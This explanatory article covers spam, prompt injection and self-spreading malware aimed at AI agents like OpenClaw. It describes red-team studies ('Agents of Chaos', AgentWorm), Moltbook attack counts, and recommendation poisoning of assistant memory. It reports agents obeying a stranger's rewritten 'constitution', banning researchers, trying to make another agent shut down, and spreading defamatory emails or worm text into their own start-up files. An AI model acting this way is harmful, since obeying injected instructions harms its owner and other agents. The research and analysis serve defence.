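# Spam and malicious software aimed at AI agents: filters, infection and disconnection

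## How messages reach an AI agent and why they can change what it does

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and channels that acts over many steps on behalf of an owner. The owner is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that may change its instructions. A channel is any route by which outside text reaches the agent, such as an email account, a chat server, a forum, a web page or the output of a tool. Agents need channels to be useful. For example, an agent that sorts an inbox has to read the mail in it, and anyone who knows the address can send mail.

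Spammers and writers of malicious software have used email against people and their computers for decades, and AI agents give them a new kind of target. A conventional computer virus does nothing until a machine runs its code. A message to an agent can be plain prose and still cause the agent to move files or send more messages, because the model that reads the prose also chooses the agent's next action. How often such messages succeed depends heavily on the model and on what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

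### OpenClaw, a personal agent

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own devices. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging channels, tools, stored memory and a scheduler. Owners shape the agent's behaviour largely by writing ordinary sentences into text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* documentation page, the software looks for a handful of these files and loads them at the start of each session. One holds operating instructions, another the agent's persona and boundaries, and another a profile of the owner. In the version that Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* covers, the main file also tells the agent to open some of the other files as its first action, so anyone who edits the main file can influence what else the agent reads.

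According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model retains nothing between sessions except what the software has saved to disk. The agent writes daily notes while it works, and a background process later distils the useful material into a long-term memory file. This file normally loads at the start of a session along with the other files. Owners can also give the agent new abilities by adding skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code.

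OpenClaw's periodic check-in, which its developers call a heartbeat, is the feature that matters most for unsolicited messages. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic log-ins, OpenClaw starts a turn in which the model reads a short checklist and acts on anything that needs attention. The first item on the developers' sample checklist is a quick scan of the inboxes, so a stranger's email can set the agent to work when nobody is at the keyboard. By default, the check-in runs in the agent's main session, and whatever the agent reads during it becomes part of the same conversation as the owner's requests.

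### One email, step by step

An email that looks like a supplier's invoice may contain, somewhere below the greeting, a request addressed to the agent rather than its owner.

The sender controls nearly everything about how an email arrives, including the time, the number of copies, the display name, the subject line and the attachments. The agent may find the email at its next check-in, or the owner may have connected a Gmail account so that each new email immediately starts a turn. An example configuration in OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub* builds the message to the model from a template that inserts the sender's name and the subject, both of which the sender chooses.

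The email then enters the context, which is the text a model uses to decide what to do next. The context already holds the start-up files, and may also hold earlier conversation and notes from memory. The sender normally cannot alter those parts, but does choose the email's length, its wording and what it claims to be. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the software labels outside text with boundary markers and removes strings that some models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. This prevents one kind of forgery, but the model still receives the words between the markers.

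Next the model interprets the email, either as something to report to the owner or as something to obey. The sender can influence this step, though not reliably, by claiming to be the owner, pleading urgency, or making a request look like a routine part of the job. Small differences in the request can matter a lot. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report on an agent that refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then forwarded the entire email thread, including the number, when somebody asked for the thread.

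A model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as one to send an email, and the software around the model carries it out. If an incoming email influences what the model writes, its sender can indirectly influence which tools the agent uses and how it uses them, within the agent's permissions. Those permissions can be broad. OpenClaw's Gmail connection handles each message in its own session, separate from the owner's other conversations, but OpenClaw's developers point out that the session still has the agent's usual tools and file access unless the owner restricts them.

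Last, an email can shape a note that the agent saves to memory, and a later session may load that note long after the email has been deleted. OpenClaw's developers regard this as the outcome an attacker most wants, and OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a defence. Software that the model cannot overrule labels each memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system itself. Untrusted material stays out of long-term memory however often the agent looks it up.

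OpenClaw's developers acknowledge gaps in these protections. Some of the labelling works only if a tool marks its output as coming from the network, and not every tool does. An owner can stop Gmail sessions from adding to memory automatically, but *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that such a session can still edit the memory files directly if its tools permit. OpenClaw does not automatically load a memory file that it has recorded as untrusted, but this helps only if it has tracked the edit.

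### Why the model has no dependable boundary

An ordinary mail program handles the same invoice without this problem. Its programmers decided in advance, and wrote into its code, what it does with each part of a message. It takes the address from one field and the body from another, and it displays the body. A request in the body for last month's invoices has no effect on the program, because the program doesn't act on what sentences mean. Mail programs do have security holes, but these usually come from faulty code or from attachments that contain code, and a programmer who finds the fault can normally repair it.

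A language model has no separate input for commands. It receives the start-up files, the owner's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Markers can show which part came from where, and developers can train a model to take those markers into account, but training only makes the model more likely to do so. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The buried request in the invoice is a simple case. OpenClaw's developers warn that even if only the owner can message the agent, emails, web pages, documents and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions.

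Because instructions and data reach the model in a single sequence, Shapira and colleagues call them "fundamentally indistinguishable" to such a system, and prompt injection a structural feature that no repair will remove. They seem right that nothing guarantees a model will tell the two apart, but they overstate the problem in current models, since good ones do so most of the time. OpenClaw's developers cite a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. The developers also cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to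 them.

A mail program never acts on a request buried in a message, but a strong model does in rare cases. A sender who can post the same message to thousands of agents at almost no cost can benefit even if very few of them comply.

A human assistant is a closer comparison, because she also receives orders and information through the same channel, which is partly why phishing works on people. But she knows who employs her, remembers this from one message to the next, and can phone her employer when an email in his name looks odd. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each. OpenClaw's prompt states who the owner is, but the model has no way to verify that a given message comes from that person. In the researchers' tests, the agents tended to satisfy whoever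 pressed hardest or had written last.

### Moltbook and ClawHub

Email is the most familiar channel, but two services that grew up around OpenClaw bring in strangers' text by other routes.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents read and answer one another's posts, so one agent's output becomes another's input. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. But *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that exposed data tied an earlier total of about 1.5 million accounts to only 17,000 people.

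ClawHub is the public registry from which owners install OpenClaw skills and plug-ins. Anyone whose account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, is old enough can upload a package. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry runs automated checks on published packages, and moderators review users' reports.

Forum posts and skills differ in how their text reaches the agent. A forum post, like the invoice, arrives as material to read, so an attacker has to get the model to treat it as an instruction. Some posts are also written to make the agent pass them on. A skill already consists of instructions, and the agent is meant to follow the skills its owner installs, so a malicious skill can work without the agent confusing data with instructions. A check is therefore most useful when the owner is deciding whether to install a skill.

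### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents and invited people to try to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from Anthropic. Each had its own virtual machine that ran around the clock, an email account and access to a server on the chat platform Discord. The agents also had unrestricted shell access, so they could issue commands directly to the operating system, in some cases with administrator rights. They could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

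Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. The agents first emailed greetings to members of the lab, using only their names. The participants could then do what they liked, and they tried impersonation, social pressure, exhausting the agents' resources and planting instructions in outside documents. The resulting paper presents eleven case studies of failure and several attacks that did not work, and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

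Some problems arose without an attacker. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same emails repeatedly because nobody had given it a stopping condition, so they eventually restricted it to unread mail. The agents also showed less initiative than their design allows. Most of their actions followed a human prompt, they rarely set up scheduled tasks unless an owner told them to, and scheduled tasks often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February. The study is therefore better evidence about agents in conversation with people than about agents handling an inbox unsupervised.

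The study also cannot show how likely any of these failures is, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate rates. They borrowed their method from penetration testing, where one counterexample is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their participants were experts who deliberately looked for weaknesses and could try again after a failure, so they were unlike most people in ordinary traffic.

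The set-up was also less strict than OpenClaw's developers advise. They do not intend several people to use one agent at once, and they recommend keeping untrusted parties off direct channels such as Discord. The researchers did not follow that advice, and they lifted the default limits on tools. This makes the Discord cases considerably weaker evidence about a carefully configured agent. It weakens the email cases less, since an owner who keeps every stranger out of the chat may still have an agent that reads strangers' mail, though with access to fewer tools.

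## Spam written for AI agents

Agent spam is unsolicited content, usually sent in bulk, whose sender wants to use up an agent's resources or influence its choices. Much of it resembles the spam people get, such as pitches for new cryptocurrencies. A person can delete a pitch after glancing at the subject line, but an agent normally has to run the text through its model to tell that it is junk.

A spammer may use prompt injection, but a plain advertisement mailed to a million agents is spam even if it contains no instructions. Phishing uses deception to get a password, a key or money from the reader. It doesn't need bulk, since a phisher may research one agent and write only to that one. Honest advertising also tries to influence choices, but it does so openly, in places where readers expect it, and gives them reasons to buy rather than orders to follow.

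### Three borderline cases

Suppose a software company emails thousands of agents to report, truthfully, that one of its products has a security flaw. If the agents' owners signed up for such notices, the email isn't spam, however many copies the company sends. If the company collected the addresses from public web pages and most of the owners have never used the product, the email is spam, and it wastes as many tokens as a false one would. The test is whether the owners consented, not whether the email is true. The same email sent without permission to owners who do use the product is therefore also spam, though most of them would be glad of the warning. This is awkward, but it seems best to keep the definition and accept that owners may want some unsolicited bulk mail.

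A shop may rewrite a product page to appeal to shopping agents. If the page lists accurate prices and measurements in a format that software reads easily, it is advertising, because it gives the agent the information it was looking for. If the page also contains text, invisible to people, that tells agents to rank the product first, that text is both spam and prompt injection, because it gives orders to an agent that requested only information. Many pages will fall in between, such as those that repeat a flattering claim dozens of times in the hope that a model gives it more weight. A useful test is whether the agent's owner would object after seeing the whole text and learning why the shop put it there.

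10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two campaigns on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, on 31 January 2026. They were run by the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which a single operator probably controlled. One campaign offered to trade votes in 5,295 posts, 4,999 of which appeared within a single minute. The other consisted of 1,884 posts that greeted the forum as a newcomer would, but also contained text made to look like a hidden system message, with commands to vote and to follow accounts. Both campaigns were spam because of their volume and purpose. Only the greetings were also prompt injection, and neither campaign was phishing, since the operator wanted votes and not secrets.

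### Wasted tokens and attention

Bulk messages are cheap to send, but each agent's owner pays for the model to read them. An agent that receives 200 junk emails a day, each 500 tokens long, uses 100,000 tokens a day reading them. Junk also takes up space in the model's limited context and leaves it with more irrelevant text to sort through when it picks its next action.

A message uses much more of an agent's resources if it sets off further work. In the "Agents of Chaos" experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether someone other than the owner could trap agents in an endless task. The idea came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

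The participants' early attempts had mixed results. When one asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, Ash checked for about three minutes and then sensibly stopped. When the same participant asked it to keep updating and checking a timestamp, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. A request to compare notes with another agent, Flux, led to six minutes of confusion, during which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and publicly posted its source code.

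The loop that lasted began when the participant told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, each time with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

That total comes to fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which would cost most owners very little. The more worrying result is that one instruction from a stranger led the agents to make new work for themselves, with lasting changes to the owner's server. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote a skill for it, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. A sender who repeated the trick with many agents, or with agents that run on an expensive model, could cause a large bill.

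Spam can also use up storage. In another of the researchers' tests, a participant sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn their owner about the growing burden. An agent may also have no way to end an unwanted exchange. During an argument on Discord, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it could not mute anyone and answered again whenever somebody new addressed it.

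### Biased recommendations and memories

Unlike an ordinary advertisement, which has to be in front of the reader when it works, one that gets into an agent's memory can influence decisions weeks later, when neither the agent nor its owner has any reason to think of it as an advertisement.

Companies already attempt this. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning." It reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

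Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools that their makers promote as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, so a company needs no expertise to take part. Microsoft compared the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, unwanted software that keeps showing ads on a person's computer. The adware comparison seems apt, because in both cases the user agrees to one thing and gets something else that persists.

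The targets were chat assistants with memory, which have fewer tools than an agent like OpenClaw, but the same method could work on an agent. It might also get past a defence that labels memories by their source. When the user clicks the button, the company's text arrives as the user's own message, so software that trusts its owner's messages may trust it.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anybody received worse advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its own Copilot. The count does show that ordinary companies are willing to try this, which matters because they far outnumber criminals and can do it openly on their own websites.

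### Cover for a harmful message

Spam can also make a more dangerous message harder to notice. An owner checking an agent's log for one odd action has much more to read if the agent has processed hundreds of junk messages. Fraudsters already flood people's inboxes so that they miss a warning from the bank.

On Moltbook, attackers hid harmful requests among ordinary-looking ones. The 1,884 greetings with embedded commands resembled the introductions that new agents routinely post. 10a Labs also describes a post that urgently asked for three votes. Its voting instructions used the agent's secret key for the site, and 10a Labs classifies the post as attempted credential theft. An agent used to granting small favours, or an owner used to seeing them in the log, could easily mistake such a request for an ordinary one.

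Microsoft also warns that once an assistant has stored a website in its memory as authoritative, it may trust the comments that strangers leave there, so a company's self-promotion could make somebody else's attack more credible. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no example of it happening. Providing cover for attacks is the least well documented of the harms from spam. The Moltbook posts show that senders combine spam with attacks, but not that the spam made any attack more likely to succeed.

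### Four counts of unwanted content on Moltbook

Most attempts at measurement have studied Moltbook, because its posts are public and easy to collect. 10a Labs used a language model to sort posts into benign and harmful. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed the site's first days for the Norwegian research institute Simula. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's paper, used keywords to count prompt injections.

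| Study | Material | Labelling | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | Language model, with manual checks | 18.28% harmful, including 1.48% malicious |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January to 5 February | Pattern matching | 15,915 attacks: 61.5% API injection, 31.9% social engineering, 3.7% prompt injection, the rest other types |
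| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, 28 to 31 January | Pattern rules and text statistics | 2.6% of posts with hidden instructions, 19.3% about cryptocurrency |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments, collected from February | Keywords, adjusted after a manual review of 500 items | 10.07% prompt injection |

None of these main results measures the rate of spam, because a post about cryptocurrency may be sincere and an attack may appear only once. Repetition is a better sign of spam. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact copies of other comments. One text appeared 10,637 times, and 136 account names posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token a total of 2,411 times. About one account in seven showed some sign of coordination, such as a numbered name or posting at the same times as another account.

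Riegler and Gautam built a spam score, which gives a post two points for being a duplicate, three for containing commands to the site's software and one for being extremely short. By their count, the site had more than 800 items of spam or bot activity in its first days. One account posted 65 identical comments. But a long, unsolicited advertisement scores zero if its wording is unique, and a language model can easily word each copy differently. As spammers do this, counts based on repetition will probably miss more spam.

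### Why the percentages differ

The studies define harmful posts differently. Most of 10a Labs' 18.28% are posts that its model classified as manipulative, a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad, and its reviewers disagreed with the model most often in this category. The 1.48% figure is more useful for security because an expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. Even so, one of the largest groups among them consists of two accounts' false predictions that civilisation will collapse.

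Zhang and colleagues report that social engineering made up 31.9% of attacks on Moltbook. They put attacks at about 4% of all content, though their own totals give 3.3%. They also conclude that social engineering, which often took the form of essays urging agents to free themselves from human control, far outperforms prompt injection. That conclusion depends on counting "API injection" separately from prompt injection. Riegler and Gautam, who built the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, define API injection as placing commands in a post in the hope that other agents will execute them. If Zhang and colleagues use the term in the same way, most people would call it prompt injection, and prompt injection's share of attacks would rise from 3.7% to about 65%.

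Keane errs in the other direction by counting embedded marketing as a kind of prompt injection. It made up 16.7% of the injections in his first, smaller sample, and much of it may have been plain spam. He also gives an injection rate of 18.85% for that sample and attributes the high figure to one very active account, but 4,209 injections among 47,735 items is only 8.8%. By his counts, the rate rose slightly when he collected more material.

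On a site where one person can post thousands of times in a minute, a study's results depend heavily on which posts it samples. The two vote campaigns of 31 January make up 3% of all the posts that 10a Labs collected. If all of those posts counted as harmful, a single operator was responsible for about 17% of the harmful posts. Riegler and Gautam's sample ends on the same day and holds fewer than half of the posts then on the site. The worst repeat offender in it has 59 duplicates, so the sample must have missed nearly all of the flood. Zhang and colleagues observed an attack rate of around 20% on the second day, but it soon fell to about 4%, so a study that stopped collecting after two days would have given a very different picture of the site.

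Automated labels also add errors. Keyword matching can't distinguish a post that carries out an attack from one that warns about it, and agents on Moltbook often discussed security. It also misses attacks that use new wording. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of prompt injection is a post containing working code for cheating the site's vote count, which is harmful but closer to a software exploit than to a hidden instruction.

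People wrote or directed much of this content. The two vote campaigns took place before Moltbook required accounts to pass a test meant to keep humans out, and 10a Labs notes that people can get around the test. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that owners were running many of the agents interactively. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that humans instructed the most manipulative agents to behave as they did. The percentages therefore don't measure how often agents start attacking one another without human direction, though a malicious post is no safer for the agent that reads it when a human is behind it.

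### Email and the open web

Rates from Moltbook probably overstate what an agent encounters elsewhere. Using the same method, Keane found lower rates of prompt injection on two other agent platforms, with 0.5% of items on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw. He credits the design of those platforms, but the samples were small, and spammers may have been less interested in them.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt-injection phrases. According to SecurityWeek, it then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found many of these, often in research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions to agents ranged from pranks and search-engine manipulation to commands for deleting files. Some were helpful, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*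 mentions pages that ask AI summarizers to tell readers to check the facts themselves.

Google saw a 32% increase in malicious instructions on the open web between November 2025 and February 2026. But Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it mostly found individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and few signs of the advanced methods described in recent research.

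*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also searched Common Crawl, starting from 3,963 known phrases. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) quotes the study's warning that its result is a lower bound, since the search may miss disguised or non-English attacks and the archive may underrepresent pages that require a log-in. About half of the instructions the study detected were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. People don't see these headers in normal browsing, and an agent's model receives them only if its browsing tool passes them on, so some of these instructions may never reach a model.

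Email is harder to study because outsiders can't collect a representative sample of other people's mail. Microsoft found its 50 prompts in email traffic but doesn't say how many links it examined, so readers can't calculate a rate.

### From exposure to harm

These figures all count what senders wrote. A post harms an agent's owner only if the agent comes across it, reads it and does something damaging because of it. Most posts probably fail at an early step. More than half of the Moltbook posts in Zhang and colleagues' data received no comment. 10a Labs says it measured exposure and did not try to find out whether any agent was compromised.

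Zhang and colleagues looked at replies to attack posts, which come a little closer to showing whether agents obey them. They labelled 7.5% of the replies as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical question. But an agent that writes a compliant reply may not have done anything else, and one that obeys a hidden command may not reply at all.

On Moltbook, attack posts had a mean score of 309, against 51 for other posts. Researchers have taken this as evidence that Moltbook rewards attacks, but four posts with scores between roughly 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' total. Because the site's vote count could be manipulated, these scores are weak evidence that the posts persuaded anyone.

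The most direct evidence of agents acting on such posts comes from a test by the security company Zenity Labs, described in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. Zenity's researchers published posts on Moltbook that linked to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints from over 70 countries had visited the site. The researchers believe the agents found the posts during their periodic check-ins and followed the links on their own. The site only recorded the visits, so they did no damage.

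The test shows that a stranger's post can get many agents to do something. But opening a link is a much smaller step than running a program or handing over a key, and many agents open links routinely in their work. The 1,000 visits can't be converted into a success rate without knowing how many agents read the posts and ignored them.

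## Malicious software for agents and how an infection spreads

Malicious software, or malware, is software that makes a machine work against its owner. On an ordinary computer it consists of code, but an agent also follows instructions written in prose, so plain text can be malware too. Text counts as malware when it is stored where the agent will return for instructions and following those instructions harms the owner. An injected request that the agent obeys once and keeps no trace of is not malware, because the sender has tricked the agent without installing anything.

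An attacker can meet that test with a skill, the agent's own start-up file, or a web document the agent has learned to consult. A check that catches one of these can easily miss the others.

### Skills, start-up files and remote documents

A malicious skill may deliver ordinary malware. Its publisher advertises a useful ability, and the set-up instructions lead the agent or its owner to run a program that, for instance, steals passwords. The program would do the same damage on a computer without an agent, and a virus scanner has a fair chance of recognising it. But a skill can also do harm through its written instructions alone, with no program for the scanner to recognise.

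Reports of a campaign on the ClawHub registry in early 2026 put the number of malicious packages at anywhere from 341 to 1,184. These counts are rough, and they don't show how many owners installed one of the packages. A single installation could still be damaging. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that ClawHub packages ran with all of the agent's privileges, outside any sandbox and without a check of the publisher's signature. This team is not the Zhang and colleagues who counted attacks on Moltbook.

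Harmful text in a start-up file can do damage without a program, because the model treats the file as its owner's standing orders. An attacker can change the file without access to the computer if the agent is allowed to edit its own files and a message can persuade it to do so. The attacker's sentences then look much like the owner's.

When a document is remote, the agent's machine may hold only a link to it. The attacker can show the agent a harmless page, wait until it saves the address, and then change the page. Anyone who inspects the agent's files will find an ordinary link, and the page may be harmless when they open it but harmful a day later.

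Shapira and colleagues describe such a case in "Agents of Chaos". A participant suggested to Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, that they write a "constitution" together, with rules for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the participant could still edit the document. The participant then added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. One holiday only had it address users in different styles, such as pirate jargon. On another, it was to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it emailed Flux to try to do so. The participant also added a table of supposedly banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

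The participant had to remind Ash to read the constitution and act on it, and Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the participant reworded the document, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The refusals therefore offered less protection than you would expect from a 50% refusal rate, because the attacker could respond to each one by editing the document and trying again.

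### Persistence, execution and propagation

Zhang and colleagues call an agent infected if harmful instructions remain in its files after the session ends, the agent executes them when it starts again, and it sends them to other agents without further help from the attacker.

The constitution came close to meeting all three. It gave a stranger influence over Ash, but that influence could not yet spread and keep going by itself. The link persisted, and Ash carried out many of the instructions behind it. Ash also gave the link to other agents and explained what the document was for, though neither the participant nor the document had told it to. But Ash acted on the holidays only after a reminder, and Shapira and colleagues don't report that any other agent saved the link or obeyed the document.

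One agent can also reach many others without infecting them. In a later test, a participant impersonated Ash's owner and asked Ash to spread a false, defamatory warning. Ash emailed it to everyone on its contact list and to others, and within minutes members of the lab were asking about the message. This would have been an infection only if the recipients had stored the message and kept sending it on.

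An openly worm-like message was less successful. A participant asked an agent to publish a fake emergency system update with instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and post false news of a data wipe. The agent decoded the hidden part of the message and refused to distribute the update. Such an update is probably easier to recognise as an attack than a shared rulebook that was harmless when the agent agreed to it.

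### Morris II and Prompt Infection

A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to another without human help. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm that targets AI email assistants. These assistants stored incoming mail and searched it for relevant passages when they wrote a new email, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A hostile email could therefore enter an assistant's context days after it arrived. It made the assistant leak data and copy the hostile text into the outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant then stored.

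Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that in attacks of this kind, the storage system does much of the copying because it keeps incoming text word for word. The assistant doesn't have to adopt a new goal, but for the same reason the attacker gains no lasting control over it. Zhang and colleagues note that Morris II stops spreading once the assistant's searches no longer bring up the email.

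Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection, also from 2024, spread among agents that work together in one system. Each agent received the harmful instructions in another agent's message, followed them and included them in its own output. Instructions could spread this way in many systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic designs for AI trading systems, found that 10 of them pass free text from one role to another.

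According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), neither Morris II nor Prompt Infection survived the end of a session. The two attacks therefore showed that harmful text could spread, but not that it could remain in an agent's configuration and become active again after a restart.

### The AgentWorm experiment

Zhang and colleagues set out to demonstrate all three parts of an infection on unmodified OpenClaw software. They ran several agents on one computer, each with its own files and settings, and connected them through a relay that imitated a shared chat channel.

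Each trial began with an agent whose start-up file the researchers had already infected. This agent then tried to infect a clean one by sharing a link to a web page with harmful set-up instructions, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the instructions directly in the chat. In each case, the aim was to get the clean agent to add the harmful text to its own start-up file. One part of the text was a task for the agent to carry out at each restart, and another was an instruction to include the message in its ordinary replies.

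The researchers also varied the harmful task. In some trials the agent was to collect information about its computer, in others to waste computing resources, and in others to fetch new orders from the attacker's website. Fetching orders gives an attacker the most flexibility, because the attacker can change them later without infecting the agent again.

The researchers tested every combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, 2,250 trials in all, with up to three attempts to persuade the agent per trial. To measure persistence, they looked for the text in the agent's start-up file. They then restarted the agent and looked for a file that the harmful task would have created. Finally, they gave it a routine request in a new channel and checked whether its answer contained the message. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent showed signs of infection in all three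 checks, which happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route for every model except Minimax-M2.5. The gap was widest for GLM-5, which was infected in 90% of trials through the skill and 39% through the other routes. A cautious model may refuse when a stranger in a chat asks it to edit its start-up file, but an agent is meant to follow its skills.

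In Zhang and colleagues' results, the worm's success against some models evidently depended on the harmful task, although they conclude that the task made no difference. When GLM-5 received the message directly, the attack succeeded 62% of the time if the task was to collect information about the computer, but only 16% of the time if it was to fetch orders from a website. The attack also succeeded less often against Kimi-K2.5 with the website task than with the others. Overall, the route mattered more than the task.

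Ash was running on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, when it adopted the constitution. A participant who could talk to Ash over a long period and rewrite the instructions after each refusal got further than you would expect from the 40% in these short trials.

### Limits of the AgentWorm figures

The rates measure how well the worm passed from one agent to the next after the researchers planted the first infection by hand. The researchers also list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. The 82% for skills therefore seems to measure how often agents followed a malicious skill's set-up instructions, not how often an owner or agent would choose that skill from thousands on ClawHub.

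The test channel was also quieter than a real one. On a busy server, other messages would compete for the model's attention, and a person might notice one agent asking another to edit its configuration. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates and slower spread in practice. But they used fixed templates for the attack, and an attacker who tailored the message to one model might do better.

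They tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their choice was still sensible for OpenClaw, because four of the five models were consistently among the ten that its users called most through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But the results are weak evidence about owners who use the large American companies' models, some of which resist prompt injection much better.

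### Carriers

An agent that passes on harmful instructions is a carrier, whether or not it follows the rest of them. AgentWorm produced many carriers that did not follow the rest. Kimi-K2.5 stored the harmful text in 65% of trials but executed the task in only 48%, because it often blocked the commands at restart even though they were already in its start-up file. It still passed the message on in 55% of trials.

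All three conditions held in 40% of Kimi-K2.5's trials. If an agent has to store the message before it can pass it on, then Kimi-K2.5 spread the message without doing the harmful task in another 15% of trials. Under the same assumption, the other models did so in 7% to 11% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners would have little reason to investigate, since the agents run no strange programs and leave no suspicious files other than the altered start-up file. A model that refuses dangerous commands protects its owner's computer but not the next agent, which may run on a more compliant model. When the researchers prevented agents from running the commands, the agents stored and spread the message almost as often as before.

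In 90 further trials, the harmful text was always still in the altered file after five restarts. The agents carried out its instructions at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. They had no reason to review the file during the test, so the result shows only that they don't clean it up on their own initiative. They might be able to if the owner asked.

### How far a message travels

To spread widely, an infection must survive many hops, or transmissions from an infected agent to a clean one. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of agents for up to five hops each. Infections averaged 4.8 hops when they spread through a skill, 4.1 through a web page, and 3.0 when agents sent the text themselves. The researchers appear to have run these tests only on Minimax-M2.5, their default model and the easiest to infect, so infections would probably survive fewer hops among more resistant agents.

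An infection weakens along the direct route because each agent has to write the message out again. Models paraphrase, so specific commands become vague and a coordinator's order turns into a suggestion from a colleague. The chance of a further hop was 74% on this route, compared with 96% for skills. An agent that recommends a skill or shares a link passes on only a pointer, and the next agent gets an exact copy from the registry or the website.

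A message can also change as it spreads without becoming less contagious. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to persuade others. They connected agents in pairs, wiped each agent's context after a conversation, and followed the ideas for up to 10 hops. An idea survived only if the agent wrote it into a file and raised it with the next agent it met.

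Many ideas lost their original content as they passed between agents. A message about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on the Linux systems they ran on. Another message, promoting AI rights, kept only its call for each agent to treat the next one as real. The proportion of agents that passed something on did not fall as the content was lost. This drift is a serious obstacle for an attacker with a specific aim, but it is less help to owners whose agents keep sending garbled messages to others.

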